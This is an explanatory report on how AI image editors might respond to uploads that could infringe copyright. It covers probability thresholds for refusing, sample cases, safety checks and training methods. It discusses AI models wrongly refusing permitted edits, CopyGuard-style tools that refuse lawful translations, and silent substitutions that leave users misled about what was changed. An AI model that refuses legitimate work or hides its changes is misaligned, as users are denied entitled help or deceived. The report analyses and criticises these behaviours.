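Searching prompts for names misses many requests for protected characters. Hoag and colleagues tested image generators with prompts that either named a subject or described its appearance. The three strictest systems refused about 80% of the prompts with names. Across all the models, the average refusal rate for descriptions was only 7% to 8%. Yin and colleagues note that a prompt for a plumber with a red hat may produce Nintendo's Mario. A user who uploads a picture of a character doesn't even need to describe it, so a provider has to consider the image and the words together.

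### Combining the signals

A provider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a signal should change its estimate that a use is unauthorised. It starts with the odds that the use is unauthorised and multiplies them by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears in unauthorised uses divided by how often it appears in all other uses. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

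Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 uploads are for unauthorised uses, a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If 60% of those uploads look professional and 40% of the others do, a professional look has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Of the 440 uploads that look professional, 120 are for unauthorised uses and 320 are not. A professional look therefore raises the probability that a use is unauthorised only from 20% to 27%.

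Suppose the picture has a stock agency's preview watermark and the user asks the model to remove it. This combination appears in 15% of the unauthorised group and 0.5% of the other group, so it is 30 times as common in the first. That gives 30 unauthorised uses and 4 others, so the chance that the use is unauthorised is 30 out of 34, or 88%. The four others might include a photographer who has lost her clean file and a customer who paid but kept only the preview.

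The probability that a use is unauthorised depends as much on how common such uses are as on the evidence in the request. If only one upload in 100 were for an unauthorised use, the same watermark request would raise that probability to only about 23%. A provider therefore needs to estimate the rate among its own users, since a family photo app and a tool for online sellers may receive very different uploads.

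Multiplying the ratios of several signals works only if each adds separate information. Stock photos usually look professional, so a provider that has already counted the preview watermark should not multiply by another 1.5 for the professional look.

### Why famous works get more protection

Copyright protects an unknown illustrator's character just as it protects a studio's, but a model is far more likely to recognise the studio's. Its training data probably includes thousands of pictures of Spider-Man labelled with his name, but may include none of a heroine from a webcomic that began last month. If the provider relies on recognition, the model may refuse to put Spider-Man on a shirt but agree to put the webcomic heroine on one.

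The research supports this concern only in part. Hoag and colleagues found that image generators refused requests for more popular subjects 1.2 times as often as requests for less popular ones. But the generators also produced the popular subjects 1.7 times as often, because they had learned what those subjects look like. These tests used text prompts. When a user uploads a picture of an obscure character, the model can copy it without having learned it in training. Obscurity then no longer protects the unknown illustrator, and the model is still slightly less likely to refuse the request.

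Fame doesn't always make work easier to recognise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, the models did best on Utagawa Kuniyoshi, a nineteenth-century Japanese printmaker, with over 80% accuracy. They scored almost zero on M.C. Escher and did poorly on Van Gogh and Dalí. But naming a painter is a different task from recognising a superhero's costume, and neither character test included characters created by little-known illustrators.

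A registry open to everyone could reduce the gap, because matching a fingerprint doesn't require the work to be famous. Computing power is not the main obstacle. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million pictures with PDQ costs about $1.29, and each fingerprint is only 32 bytes.

Getting access to matching systems and agreeing on common standards are harder. YouTube limits Content ID to rights holders with a substantial catalogue, which excludes most individual artists. In September 2026, C2PA's list of methods for recovering lost credentials included nine fingerprints, but only ISCC was an open standard that also covered audio and video. In its default form, ISCC detected 42.7% of altered copies in the benchmark, fewer than PDQ.

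An open registry would also have to check who is registering what. Otherwise, someone could register an illustrator's drawing before she does and make her own uploads look unauthorised. Artists may worry about unpublished work too, because the researchers could reconstruct recognisable thumbnails from some learned fingerprints. Scrambling the fingerprints with a key prevented this as long as the key stayed secret, but also reduced detection.

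Even a good registry would protect an unknown artist's pictures better than her characters. A fingerprint can find a cropped copy of a registered drawing, but it may not recognise the same heroine in a new pose. A vision-language model can recognise Spider-Man in almost any pose because it has learned what he looks like. To protect the webcomic artist's heroine similarly, the registry would need several reference pictures of her, and the provider would need a model that could compare them with each upload without flagging unrelated red-haired women in green coats.

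## Choosing between editing, changing the request, flagging and refusing

For most uploads, an editing model should make the edit without mentioning rights. It can rarely be sure that a use is unauthorised, and a wrong refusal denies the edit to a user who did nothing wrong. Stronger responses make sense for the few kinds of request where the evidence is good and the likely harm is serious. Even then, the model can often do something more useful than refuse.

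### Six possible responses

Suppose a user uploads an illustration of a lighthouse with an artist's signature in the corner. The right response depends mostly on what the user wants done with the image.

| Response | What the user asks for | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Edit as asked | Warmer colours | "Here's the picture with warmer colours." |
| Edit with a flag | A banner for an online shop | "Here's your banner. The illustration is signed, so if it isn't yours, check that you have permission to use it in a shop." |
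| Ask a question | A square crop | "Should I keep the lighthouse or the boat? A square won't fit both." |
| Offer a safe alternative | A café logo based on the drawing, which the user found online | "I can't base your logo on this artist's drawing, so I've designed a new lighthouse for you." |
| Decline one part | A wider version for a blog, without the signature | "I've widened the picture. I left the signature on because it shows whose work it is." |
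| Decline the whole | Prints to sell under the user's own name | "I can't help sell another artist's illustration as your own." |

When the model flags a concern, it should give the user something to act on, such as a permission to check. It should ask only questions that help it do the job, so it shouldn't ask "Did you draw this?" OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) advises weighing the cost of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking and, where possible, making a first attempt while asking. If a square crop can't fit both the lighthouse and the boat, the model could keep the lighthouse and offer a second version with the boat.

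OpenAI also gives an example of declining only part of a request. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes people of one race, the model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and tell the user it left that out. The same approach suits an edit in which only one separable step is a problem.

A model can offer a safe alternative or make one straight away. A finished logo is more useful to a café owner than an offer to discuss one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 200 harmful text requests and studied how they refused. About 55% of the refusals offered other help, but only 39% provided any.

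### Four positions on unverified uploads

Disagreements about these responses are usually about whose judgement should count when nobody can verify permission. OpenAI comes closest to trusting the user and acting on complaints. The user knows where the picture came from and what it is for, information the model usually lacks. Photo editors have worked this way for decades. A complaint also brings in the artist, who can recognise her own work far more reliably than any filter. This approach fits OpenAI's wider aim, stated in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), of AI that "more people can access, understand, and help shape".

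The best objection is that an artist can complain only about copies she finds. A stand-alone editor returns the picture only to the user, so the artist may not learn of the copy until prints are on sale, if she learns of it at all. She also has to search for copies and report them without pay, while the user and the company benefit from the edit.

The artists who protested against X's edit button want edits to require the creator's prior consent, and SAG-AFTRA demanded something similar from Meta. "No artist wants others to be able to manipulate or steal their art," wrote one person quoted by Creative Bloq. Copyright already gives creators the exclusive right to authorise adaptations, and asking before using someone's work is ordinary courtesy. Asking first also puts the effort on the person who wants the edit, whereas an opt-out makes the artist find every service that might edit her work.

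But a consent rule would block many uses that the law allows without consent. A film critic would need the studio's approval to mark up a still, and a parodist would need approval from the target of the parody. Many owners are also impossible to find, and a stand-alone editor can ask only the user. The rule works much better on a social network, which records who posted each picture and could ask that person before showing other users an edit button.

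Film studios want image models to block works that rights holders list. Disney and Universal want Midjourney to refuse prompts for their characters and screen its outputs, and Creative Bloq notes that the Motion Picture Association opposed OpenAI's Sora. Rights holders know what they own, so a list removes guesswork. It is also predictable, and anyone can test whether it works. Hoag and colleagues show that strict blocking is technically possible, since two Amazon models and one from Runway refused almost every prompt that named a character or celebrity. Overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's commercial models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2, and company policy probably explains much of the gap.

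A list of protected works can identify what a picture shows but not whether a particular use is allowed, so it would treat the critic, the licensed toy maker and the counterfeiter alike. It also leaves gaps. An illustrator whose work isn't listed gets no protection, and even the models that refused most often refused 2% or fewer of the prompts for company logos.

The fourth position is to judge the request and its likely effect. Anthropic comes close to this when it asks Claude to weigh creators' rights against legitimate uses of their work. Joanne Jang at OpenAI also came close when she argued for focusing on real-world harm. This approach can distinguish a still marked up for a review from the same still printed on a shirt. It can also protect an unknown artist, because a user who says they plan to sell her drawing has made the problem clear even if the model doesn't recognise her.

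Critics can reply that such judgements are unpredictable. Two users with the same request may get different answers, and a user can leave out their purpose. Models may also overlook evidence about rights, as they often overlooked copyright notices in tests by Xu and colleagues.

Judging the request is still the best starting point because it is the only approach based on what the user wants to do, but it needs support from the others. Complaints can catch misuse that the model couldn't have seen, a match with a rights holder's list can count as evidence, and a platform that knows who posted a picture can ask for consent. Judgements will also vary less if the company decides most of them in advance for whole classes of request.

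### When refusing does more good than harm

A simple calculation helps the model decide whether to refuse. Let p be the probability that the use is unauthorised, H the harm an unauthorised edit would do, and B the benefit an honest user loses when wrongly refused. Let r be the share of the harm that refusing prevents, which is often well below 1 because a refused user can open another app.

If the model makes the edit, the expected cost is pH. If it refuses, honest users lose B, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the unprevented part of the harm still occurs. The expected cost of refusing is therefore (1 − p)B + p(1 − r)H. Refusing is better when

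(1 − p)B + p(1 − r)H < pH

Subtracting p(1 − r)H from both sides leaves (1 − p)B < prH. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > B ÷ (B + rH)

Suppose the harm is four times the benefit. If refusing prevents all of the harm, the model should refuse once the chance of unauthorised use passes a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If it prevents only a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If it prevents none, the threshold is 100% and refusing never helps.

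A model can be fairly sure that a use is unauthorised and still have little reason to refuse, because the harm may be trivial or the user may be able to do the same thing on a phone in seconds.

### How a flag or a safe alternative changes the choice

The formula compares only editing and refusing, but the same calculation can include other responses, again with H at four times B and r at 0.25. Suppose a flag takes a little of every user's attention, a loss worth 2% of B, and enough people heed it to prevent 5% of the harm. Suppose also that a safe alternative gives honest users 60% of what they wanted and prevents as much harm as a refusal. The table shows the expected loss from each response, with B set to 1. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

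| Response | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit as asked | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| Edit with a flag | 0.21 | 0.78 | 1.54 | 2.68 |
| Safe alternative | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Refuse | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

Editing as asked is the best choice up to a probability of 10%. Flagging is slightly better from there to about 32%, and the safe alternative is best above that. Refusing is never the best choice in this example, because the alternative prevents just as much harm and still gives honest users something.

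Refusing becomes the best choice if the alternative prevents much less harm, for instance because the "new" character is the old one only trivially changed. It is also the only choice left when the user has no lawful purpose that an alternative could serve. The case for flagging depends more on the assumptions. Flagging is worse than saying nothing if it persuades nobody, and even if it persuades 5% of users, as assumed here, it is barely better than saying nothing at a probability of 20%.

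### What the formula leaves out

The user gets the benefit and the artist suffers the harm, but the formula adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. Someone who believes that creators have a right to say no will not accept that a large enough benefit to strangers cancels that right.

It also gives no weight to an unauthorised user's benefit. That seems fair for a counterfeiter, but less so for a couple who retouch a wedding photo without realising the studio owns the copyright.

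The value of r depends on what other companies do. Each provider can argue that its refusal would achieve little because its competitors would make the edit. If every provider reasons this way, none refuses, even though refusing together might have prevented most of the harm. A provider should therefore be wary of setting r very low for requests that the whole industry could reasonably decline.

The formula averages over all users, so it doesn't show who is wrongly refused most often. If the model refuses pictures because they look polished or are signed, it will turn away professional artists most often, usually over their own work. The formula also omits the provider's legal exposure. A provider must obey a court order even when that inconveniences users, and it may decline some edits because it could be liable for them, even when refusing would protect the artist very little.

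### Eight requests

In the cases below, H is four times B and r is 0.25, giving a threshold of 50%, unless the facts suggest otherwise.

A man uploads a torn 1960s portrait of his grandmother, with a studio's stamp in the corner, and asks the model to repair it. The studio may still own the copyright, so p could be high. But the studio, if it still exists, loses almost nothing from one repaired family picture, and the family may have no other copy. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, the threshold is about 98%. The model should restore the portrait without flagging it. It should leave the stamp alone, because guessing at missing letters could credit the wrong studio.

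Correcting a photo's colours is easier still. Any phone can do it, so refusing prevents almost no harm. With r at 0.02, the threshold is about 93%. The model should make the edit even if the file's metadata names a professional photographer.

In the earlier Bayes' rule illustration, a request to remove a stock agency's preview watermark had an 88% chance of being unauthorised, or about 23% on a service where unauthorised uses are rare. The lower figure is below the usual threshold, but a customer who has paid can normally download a clean file, so a wrong refusal does less harm than usual. If it does a quarter as much harm, the threshold drops to 20% and the model should decline to remove the watermark on both services. It can still make other changes to the preview and suggest downloading the licensed file. A wrong refusal would do more harm to a photographer who wants her own name removed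 from her only copy, so the model should believe her unless something contradicts her.

Suppose a user uploads a frame from an animated film and wants its hero on shirts to sell at a market. Few market traders have a studio's licence, and the shirts would compete with the studio's own merchandise. But selling attractive shirts is a lawful purpose, so the model should decline to use the hero and design an original character instead. This approach would wrongly refuse a licensed manufacturer, so a business version of the product could record licences in advance.

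Another user uploads the poster for a monster film and asks the model to replace the monster with a giant pothole, to mock the council's road repairs. Because the joke isn't about the film, the edit's legal position is uncertain, at least in the United States. But the likely harm is small, since nobody will treat the edited poster as a substitute for the film, and refusing would suppress political humour. The model should make the edit without a flag. The word "parody" shouldn't count for much by itself, because the original poster with that word printed underneath is still a copy.

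A bakery owner uploads a competitor's illustration of a smiling loaf and asks for the same picture, changed just enough that the competitor can't complain. He has said whose picture it is and why he wants the changes, so he is very likely trying to copy someone else's protected work. The model should decline to redraw the illustration. The competitor doesn't own the idea of a smiling loaf, so the model can draw a new one from a written description. It should not use the upload as a reference, because it might carry over the original's pose and linework.

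A woman uploads her own holiday photo and asks for it in the style of a living illustrator. Copyright doesn't ordinarily protect style, so p is low and the formula supports making the edit. The formula leaves out the illustrator's strongest objection, which is that cheap imitations could reduce her commissions even if none of them infringes. A company can reasonably decline to imitate living artists by name, but it should present this as its own policy, not as copyright law. A sensible compromise is to apply general features, such as flat colours and thick outlines, and tell the user that the model hasn't tried to match the named artist. If the woman also uploads one of the illustrator's drawings as a guide, the model should avoid copying its figures or composition.

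In the last case, a user uploads four comic pages, says she drew them and asks for a fifth. Her claim is weak evidence, but nothing contradicts it. If it is true, a refusal would stop an author from using her own characters. Even if one in ten such claims is false, that is far below the threshold, so the model should draw the page. If the pages carry a different name, it might be a pen name, so the model should at most flag it. If the model recognises the pages as part of someone else's published series, it should offer to help with a comic about new characters instead.

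### A default and what would change it

By default, the model should edit as asked, without comment. If a user wants someone else's rights information removed, describes a clearly unauthorised use, or asks for a recognisable character on goods for sale, the model should decline only the part that causes the problem and make a safe alternative if a lawful purpose remains. It should flag only specific details that the user may have missed, such as a signature on a picture meant for a shop.

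The product can change this default. A company that also prints and sells the result controls the step at which most of the harm occurs, so its refusals prevent more. If r rises to 0.75, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. A public gallery raises the possible harm because more people see each picture. Reliable licence records weaken the case for refusing because they lower p for the customers they cover. A brief from a company that has contracted for edits to its own characters also lowers p.

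Providers should also make changes in response to complaints. If most reports about an app concern one type of edit, the provider probably underestimated p for that edit.

### Ownership tick-boxes

Some services ask users to declare that they have the rights. In March 2024, a forum volunteer writing in *What happens to our own Reference Images in Firefly?* quoted the notice that Adobe's Firefly showed to people uploading a picture as a style guide. It told them that they "must have the rights to use any third-party images" and that Firefly would store their upload history as thumbnails. According to an Adobe fact sheet, the company keeps the thumbnail of a style reference with the user's identity, the prompt and a code identifying the output. This record can help Adobe investigate a complaint, but it includes a small copy of what may be a private picture.

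Voice cloning shows that a user's declaration does little by itself. Consumer Reports examined six products that imitate a person's voice from a recording, and four of them asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Lovo made one of the four. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* reports that Lovo's terms required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a user cloned, but that the company did not appear to check for it.

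Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. One of the six companies, Descript, already required users to record themselves reading a consent statement, though the investigators thought this was easy to get around. Consent is even harder to confirm for an uploaded photograph, because it rarely shows the photographer, whereas a voice recording contains the voice of the person whose consent matters.

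The provider also learns almost nothing from a box that nearly everyone ticks. Suppose 20% of users are unauthorised, and 95% of them tick the box, as do 99% of authorised users. A tick then lowers the probability of unauthorised use only to about 19%. The few people who stop may be the most careful. The couple with the wedding photo can't truthfully say that they own the rights, so they must either make a false statement or give up a harmless edit.

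If a company wants a declaration from users, it should ask whether they have permission or don't need it, which covers critics as well as owners. Asking once, at the first upload, is enough. A ticked box should not lead the model to make an edit it would otherwise decline.

### Warnings that lecture

A flag can be accurate and still insult the person who reads it. "This picture is signed, so check your licence before printing" tells the user a fact and what to do about it. "Using artists' work without permission is theft, and you should respect creators" implies that the user lacks permission, which the model doesn't know. If 20% of uploads are for unauthorised uses, four out of five people who receive the second message have done nothing wrong.

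Language models tend towards the second style when they refuse. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical or legal reason, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. No refusals used softening language such as "I'm afraid this might". OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. The researchers warn of "moral condescension toward the user".

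They did not test how users react, and they deliberately chose harmful requests, some of which deserved a firm answer. An ambiguous upload doesn't deserve one, and a reason based on the company's policy is often more accurate and more polite than a guess about the user's motives. The model can truthfully tell anyone "I don't remove stock agencies' watermarks", but it may be mistaken if it says "you're trying to avoid paying".

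A model that declines an edit should also give a short reason. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot responses after reading a harmless or harmful motive for each request. Flat refusals produced the worst reactions, and adding an explanation helped. The study left out copyright requests, so it supports this recommendation only indirectly. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid "being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking" when they decline to help with something illicit.

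### Changes the user isn't told about

A model can also avoid an argument by producing something else without telling the user. If a father uploads a picture of a film heroine for his daughter's birthday card and the model returns a generic princess, he may think the model is bad at drawing and try several more times. Or he may give his daughter the card and learn from her that it shows the wrong character.

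An image model misleads the user if it changes a request because of a policy and doesn't say so. Someone who asks for a specific change and receives a picture without comment will reasonably assume that the model made that change and left everything else alone. The model has then let the user believe something false, even though every word of its reply may be true.

The damage can be worse when the change is small. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the model to brighten a photo of damaged stock for an insurance claim, and the model also removes the brand from the boxes. The shopkeeper may not notice and send the insurer the altered photo. A critic could publish a film still without realizing that the model had replaced a costume, and then describe a costume that was never in the film.

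Two of OpenAI's rules conflict with such changes. When transforming text, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. It should also avoid "lying by omission", which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it misleading to give only the kilometres.

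Even so, users may like quiet substitutions. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the most popular way of withholding an answer was a vague reply that sounded cooperative and never mentioned refusing. The researchers call this "an illusion of compliance". It lowered ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and even transparency less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

That result is a poor argument for silent edits, because participants rated each reply as soon as they had read it, and the study did not follow what happened when people relied on the replies. An altered picture can look finished, so users may not notice the change as easily as they would notice that an answer is vague. The result does suggest that people value getting something useful, and a model can provide that by openly offering a safe alternative.

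Some systems change a user's request without telling them before the image model runs. According to Hoag and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3, an older generator, lists five safety measures, and only the one on prompt rewriting specifically mentions intellectual property. Rewriting can be a good way to produce a safe alternative, but a user who sees only the picture can't tell whether the system changed the request or misunderstood it.

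A disclosure can be one sentence, such as "I drew a new princess because I can't put this film character on a card." It doesn't need to reveal how the filter works. When an app calls the model and there is no chat window, the provider can send the notice in a separate field beside the image, so that the app's developer can show it to the user. The father can then choose the new princess, buy a licensed card, or object that the company's rule is too strict for a birthday card.

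## Building and training the behaviour

A company can put its policy into practice by adding checks around the image model, training the model to respond differently, or both. OpenAI has described both approaches, although mostly for problems other than copyright. Published research on copyright mainly covers text and pictures made from text prompts, so some of the advice below on training an editing model is inference.

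### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, on its new models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers the image model it released in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the September version. Version 2.6 followed in November. By then people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so nearly all the checks have to run without a human reviewer.

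Suppose a user uploads a stock agency's watermarked preview and types "clean this up for my poster". In version 2.5, the request goes through these checks:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, the image generator never receives it.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which can process both text and pictures, checks everything that goes into the generator, including the upload.
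3. The system analyses the upload and the instruction together to look for malicious edits. OpenAI lists this joint check for version 2.5 but not for 2.0.
4. The generator makes the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it.

OpenAI also monitors use afterwards. In its work on biological risks, for example, it sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

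OpenAI explains these checks mainly in terms of harms such as sexual and violent images. The table applies them to rights problems, based on the information each check receives.

| Check | Rights problem it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request text | "Remove the watermark", or a plan to sell someone else's drawing | "Clean this up", when the upload has a watermark |
| Uploaded image | A watermark, signature or famous character | What the user wants to do with the picture |
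| Image and request together | A request to clean up a watermarked preview | Permission that neither the image nor the request mentions |
| Finished image | A famous character that the user didn't ask for | A missing signature, unless the check can also see the upload |
| Later monitoring | One account that removes hundreds of watermarks | A single harmful edit |

The joint check of image and instruction matters most for an editing model. "Clean this up" is a harmless instruction on its own, and people have good reasons to upload a watermarked preview, such as seeing how it looks in a layout, but the combination is suspicious because the user may be asking to remove the watermark.

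*PixelART* (2026), which presents a model that splits a flat picture into editable layers, recommends two safeguards for anyone who offers the model as a product. The first would refuse any upload in which software detects protected material, which would stop a film critic from marking up a still. The second would reject requests in which the user selects a watermark or signature for editing. This simple check would allow the critic's edits, but it would also stop a photographer from removing her own watermark or signature, so it needs an exception for users with evidence of ownership. The researchers do not test either safeguard.

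### Changing the policy without retraining the checker

A conventional classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a company has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier when the policy changes. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner instead takes the written policy as input for each judgement. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions.

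This flexibility would be useful for copyright. If a court ordered a company to stop generating images of a certain superhero, the company could add a paragraph to the policy the same day, and remove it if it later got a licence.

Having a model read a policy for every request takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total. TechInformed reports that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better than OpenAI's open models of this kind on some complex risks, and that computing demands and delay can make it impractical to run a reasoning model all the time. An editing service could run a lightweight watermark detector on every upload and use the reasoning model only when the detector's result or the user's instruction needs a closer look.

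OpenAI often starts with stricter policies after a launch and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. A company that did this for every protected upload would initially turn away many people editing their own family photos. It would do better to start by being strict about only a few kinds of request, such as removing a stock agency's watermark.

### No results for copyright

For version 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole stack with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the model called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the stack blocked an unsafe one in 21.9% of cases, and the user would have seen an unsafe one in the remaining 1.09%. Version 2.0 would have shown the user an unsafe picture in 1.64% of cases on the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

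OpenAI breaks these results down into nine groups, none of which is copyright: sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing and "other". The wrongdoing group covers violent and nonviolent acts, but OpenAI does not say whether it includes infringement. The examples it gives for "other" include religious figures and fabricated pictures of real people, but not protected works. OpenAI's April card gives only overall totals for version 2.0, and the September card adds results for that version in the same nine groups.

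These results therefore don't show how well the stack handles a signed illustration or a watermarked preview. They also don't measure wrong refusals. Every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden picture, so a stack that blocked everything would have received a perfect score for not showing unsafe pictures.

### How safe-completion training works

Checks can only stop a bad picture, but training can teach the model to make a better one. Older safety training taught language models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this sorting can fail. OpenAI's o3 model gave precise figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused when someone asked for the same figures more bluntly.

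Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It has two stages.

The first stage uses worked examples. The researchers give a model a request, the written policy for that kind of request and an instruction to consult the policy. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and another model removes the examples with unsafe answers. They then train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers without the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples teach it to answer in full, give only the safe part, or decline with a reason and an alternative.

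The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. One grader scores how well the answer follows the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is

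r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness score and s is the safety score.

Suppose a market trader uploads a frame from an animated film and wants to put its hero on shirts. If the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, drawing the hero might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an original character that would look good on a shirt 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. With these illustrative rewards, the model learns to design an original character.

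The same formula can train the wrong behaviour if the safety grader is too cautious. Suppose a couple uploads their wedding photo and asks the model to remove a fire extinguisher. Nothing in the upload shows whether they have permission, so the grader gives the edit 0.6 for safety. The edit is exactly what they wanted, so it scores 1 for helpfulness and its reward is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If an alternative, such as a newly generated wedding scene, scored 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward would be 0.7, and the model would learn to replace the couple's photo. An edit that scores 1 for helpfulness earns more than a fully safe alternative only if its safety score is higher than the alternative's helpfulness score. A copyright grader should therefore give a safety score of 1 to any edit that the policy allows, even when nobody can be certain who owns the picture.

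### What the training achieved

Yuan and colleagues compared two language models that differed only in their safety training. They collected four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and sensitive information. The model with safe-completion training was safer on prompts that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

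On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. None of the tests covered copyright, and all the answers were text.

OpenAI has since used the method in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has an instant mode and a thinking mode. Thinking mode can reason and use tools such as web search before it makes a picture. OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts designed to break its policies. It repeated the prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few bad pictures to measure the checks accurately. The table shows the results.

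| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke policy | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Share of those that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images that both checks missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

OpenAI credits safe-completion training for the drop from 22.0% to 6.7%. This training taught the thinking model to turn bad requests into safe ones. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the two modes differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training the way Yuan and colleagues' experiment did.

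The last row of the table shows that users would have seen almost the same share of bad pictures in either mode. The thinking model made far fewer, but the checks missed more of those that remained. Perhaps the training had removed the obvious violations and left those harder to recognise. A company that improves its model should therefore test the checks again, because their old accuracy may no longer apply.

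### Whether it would carry over to copyright

Safe-completion training suits some copyright requests well. The market trader mainly wants a shirt that sells, and an original character can serve that purpose. The method also doesn't require guessing whether the trader is dishonest, since the original character is acceptable either way.

Grading the output alone works badly for some requests because a picture often doesn't reveal whether an edit was lawful. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, so a grader can judge them from the text alone. But if a model recolours an illustration, the result is the same whether the artist or a copyist asked for it. To score the edit, the grader also needs the upload, the conversation and any evidence of permission.

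Alternatives are also less useful when the user wants one particular picture. Someone who asks about a dangerous experiment may learn something from a general explanation, but a man who wants his grandmother's torn portrait repaired gains nothing from a portrait of another woman. For such requests, the model has to make the edit, make part of it or decline.

OpenAI's image test also does not show whether users knew about the changes. It counts a safe picture as a success, whether or not the model explained that it had drawn something else. A model trained on that measure alone could learn to make silent substitutions that mislead users.

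A more cautious option is to improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this for a language model by making its refusals more explanatory and constructive. This could help an editing model that already declines the right requests, but not one that wrongly refuses family photos, because it would still refuse them.

### The CopyGuard study

A December 2025 study by Xu and colleagues is closer to the upload problem because it tests how models treat protected text that a user supplies as an image. The researchers collected 100 book excerpts, 50 news articles, 50 song lyrics and 50 pieces of software documentation. They showed each text without a copyright notice and with each of four kinds of notice, and wrote ten versions of each request to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate it. This produced 50,000 pairs of text and request.

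The researchers counted all four tasks as potential infringement and treated refusal as the right response. They judged that 11 of the 12 models struggled to recognise and respect copyrighted material.

They then added a tool called CopyGuard, which works in four steps:

1. It reads the text in the image and looks for words such as "copyright" or "all rights reserved".
2. If it finds no notice, it searches the web for the source, and a language model with web access checks whether the work is still in copyright.
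3. Meanwhile, a model judges whether the user's request could infringe and suggests a safer version, such as a summary.
4. If the work is protected and the request looks risky, CopyGuard warns the main model and explains why.

The table shows how often the four commercial models refused before and after the researchers added CopyGuard, using texts without a copyright notice.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average |
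|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% → 100% | 2% → 80% | 6% → 27% | 12% → 59% | 22% → 66% |
| GPT-4o | 91% → 100% | 53% → 83% | 8% → 37% | 95% → 87% | 62% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% → 100% | 1% → 27% | 0% → 27% | 1% → 92% | 1% → 62% |
| Claude 3.7 | 22% → 100% | 0% → 26% | 2% → 44% | 3% → 85% | 7% → 64% |

The other eight models, which anyone can download, refused between 3% and 7% of requests on average without CopyGuard and between 49% and 80% with it. CopyGuard raised refusals in every case in the table except translation by GPT-4o, where they fell slightly.

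A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. One of the extraction requests asks only for the first sentence of the text in the image, and quoting one sentence is often lawful. CopyGuard's instructions list translating a passage into French as an example of a request likely to infringe. Under OpenAI's transformation rule, a model should normally translate text that the user provides. If a tourist photographs a guidebook page and asks what it says in English, a refusal counts as a success in the study but would probably be a mistake under OpenAI's rule.

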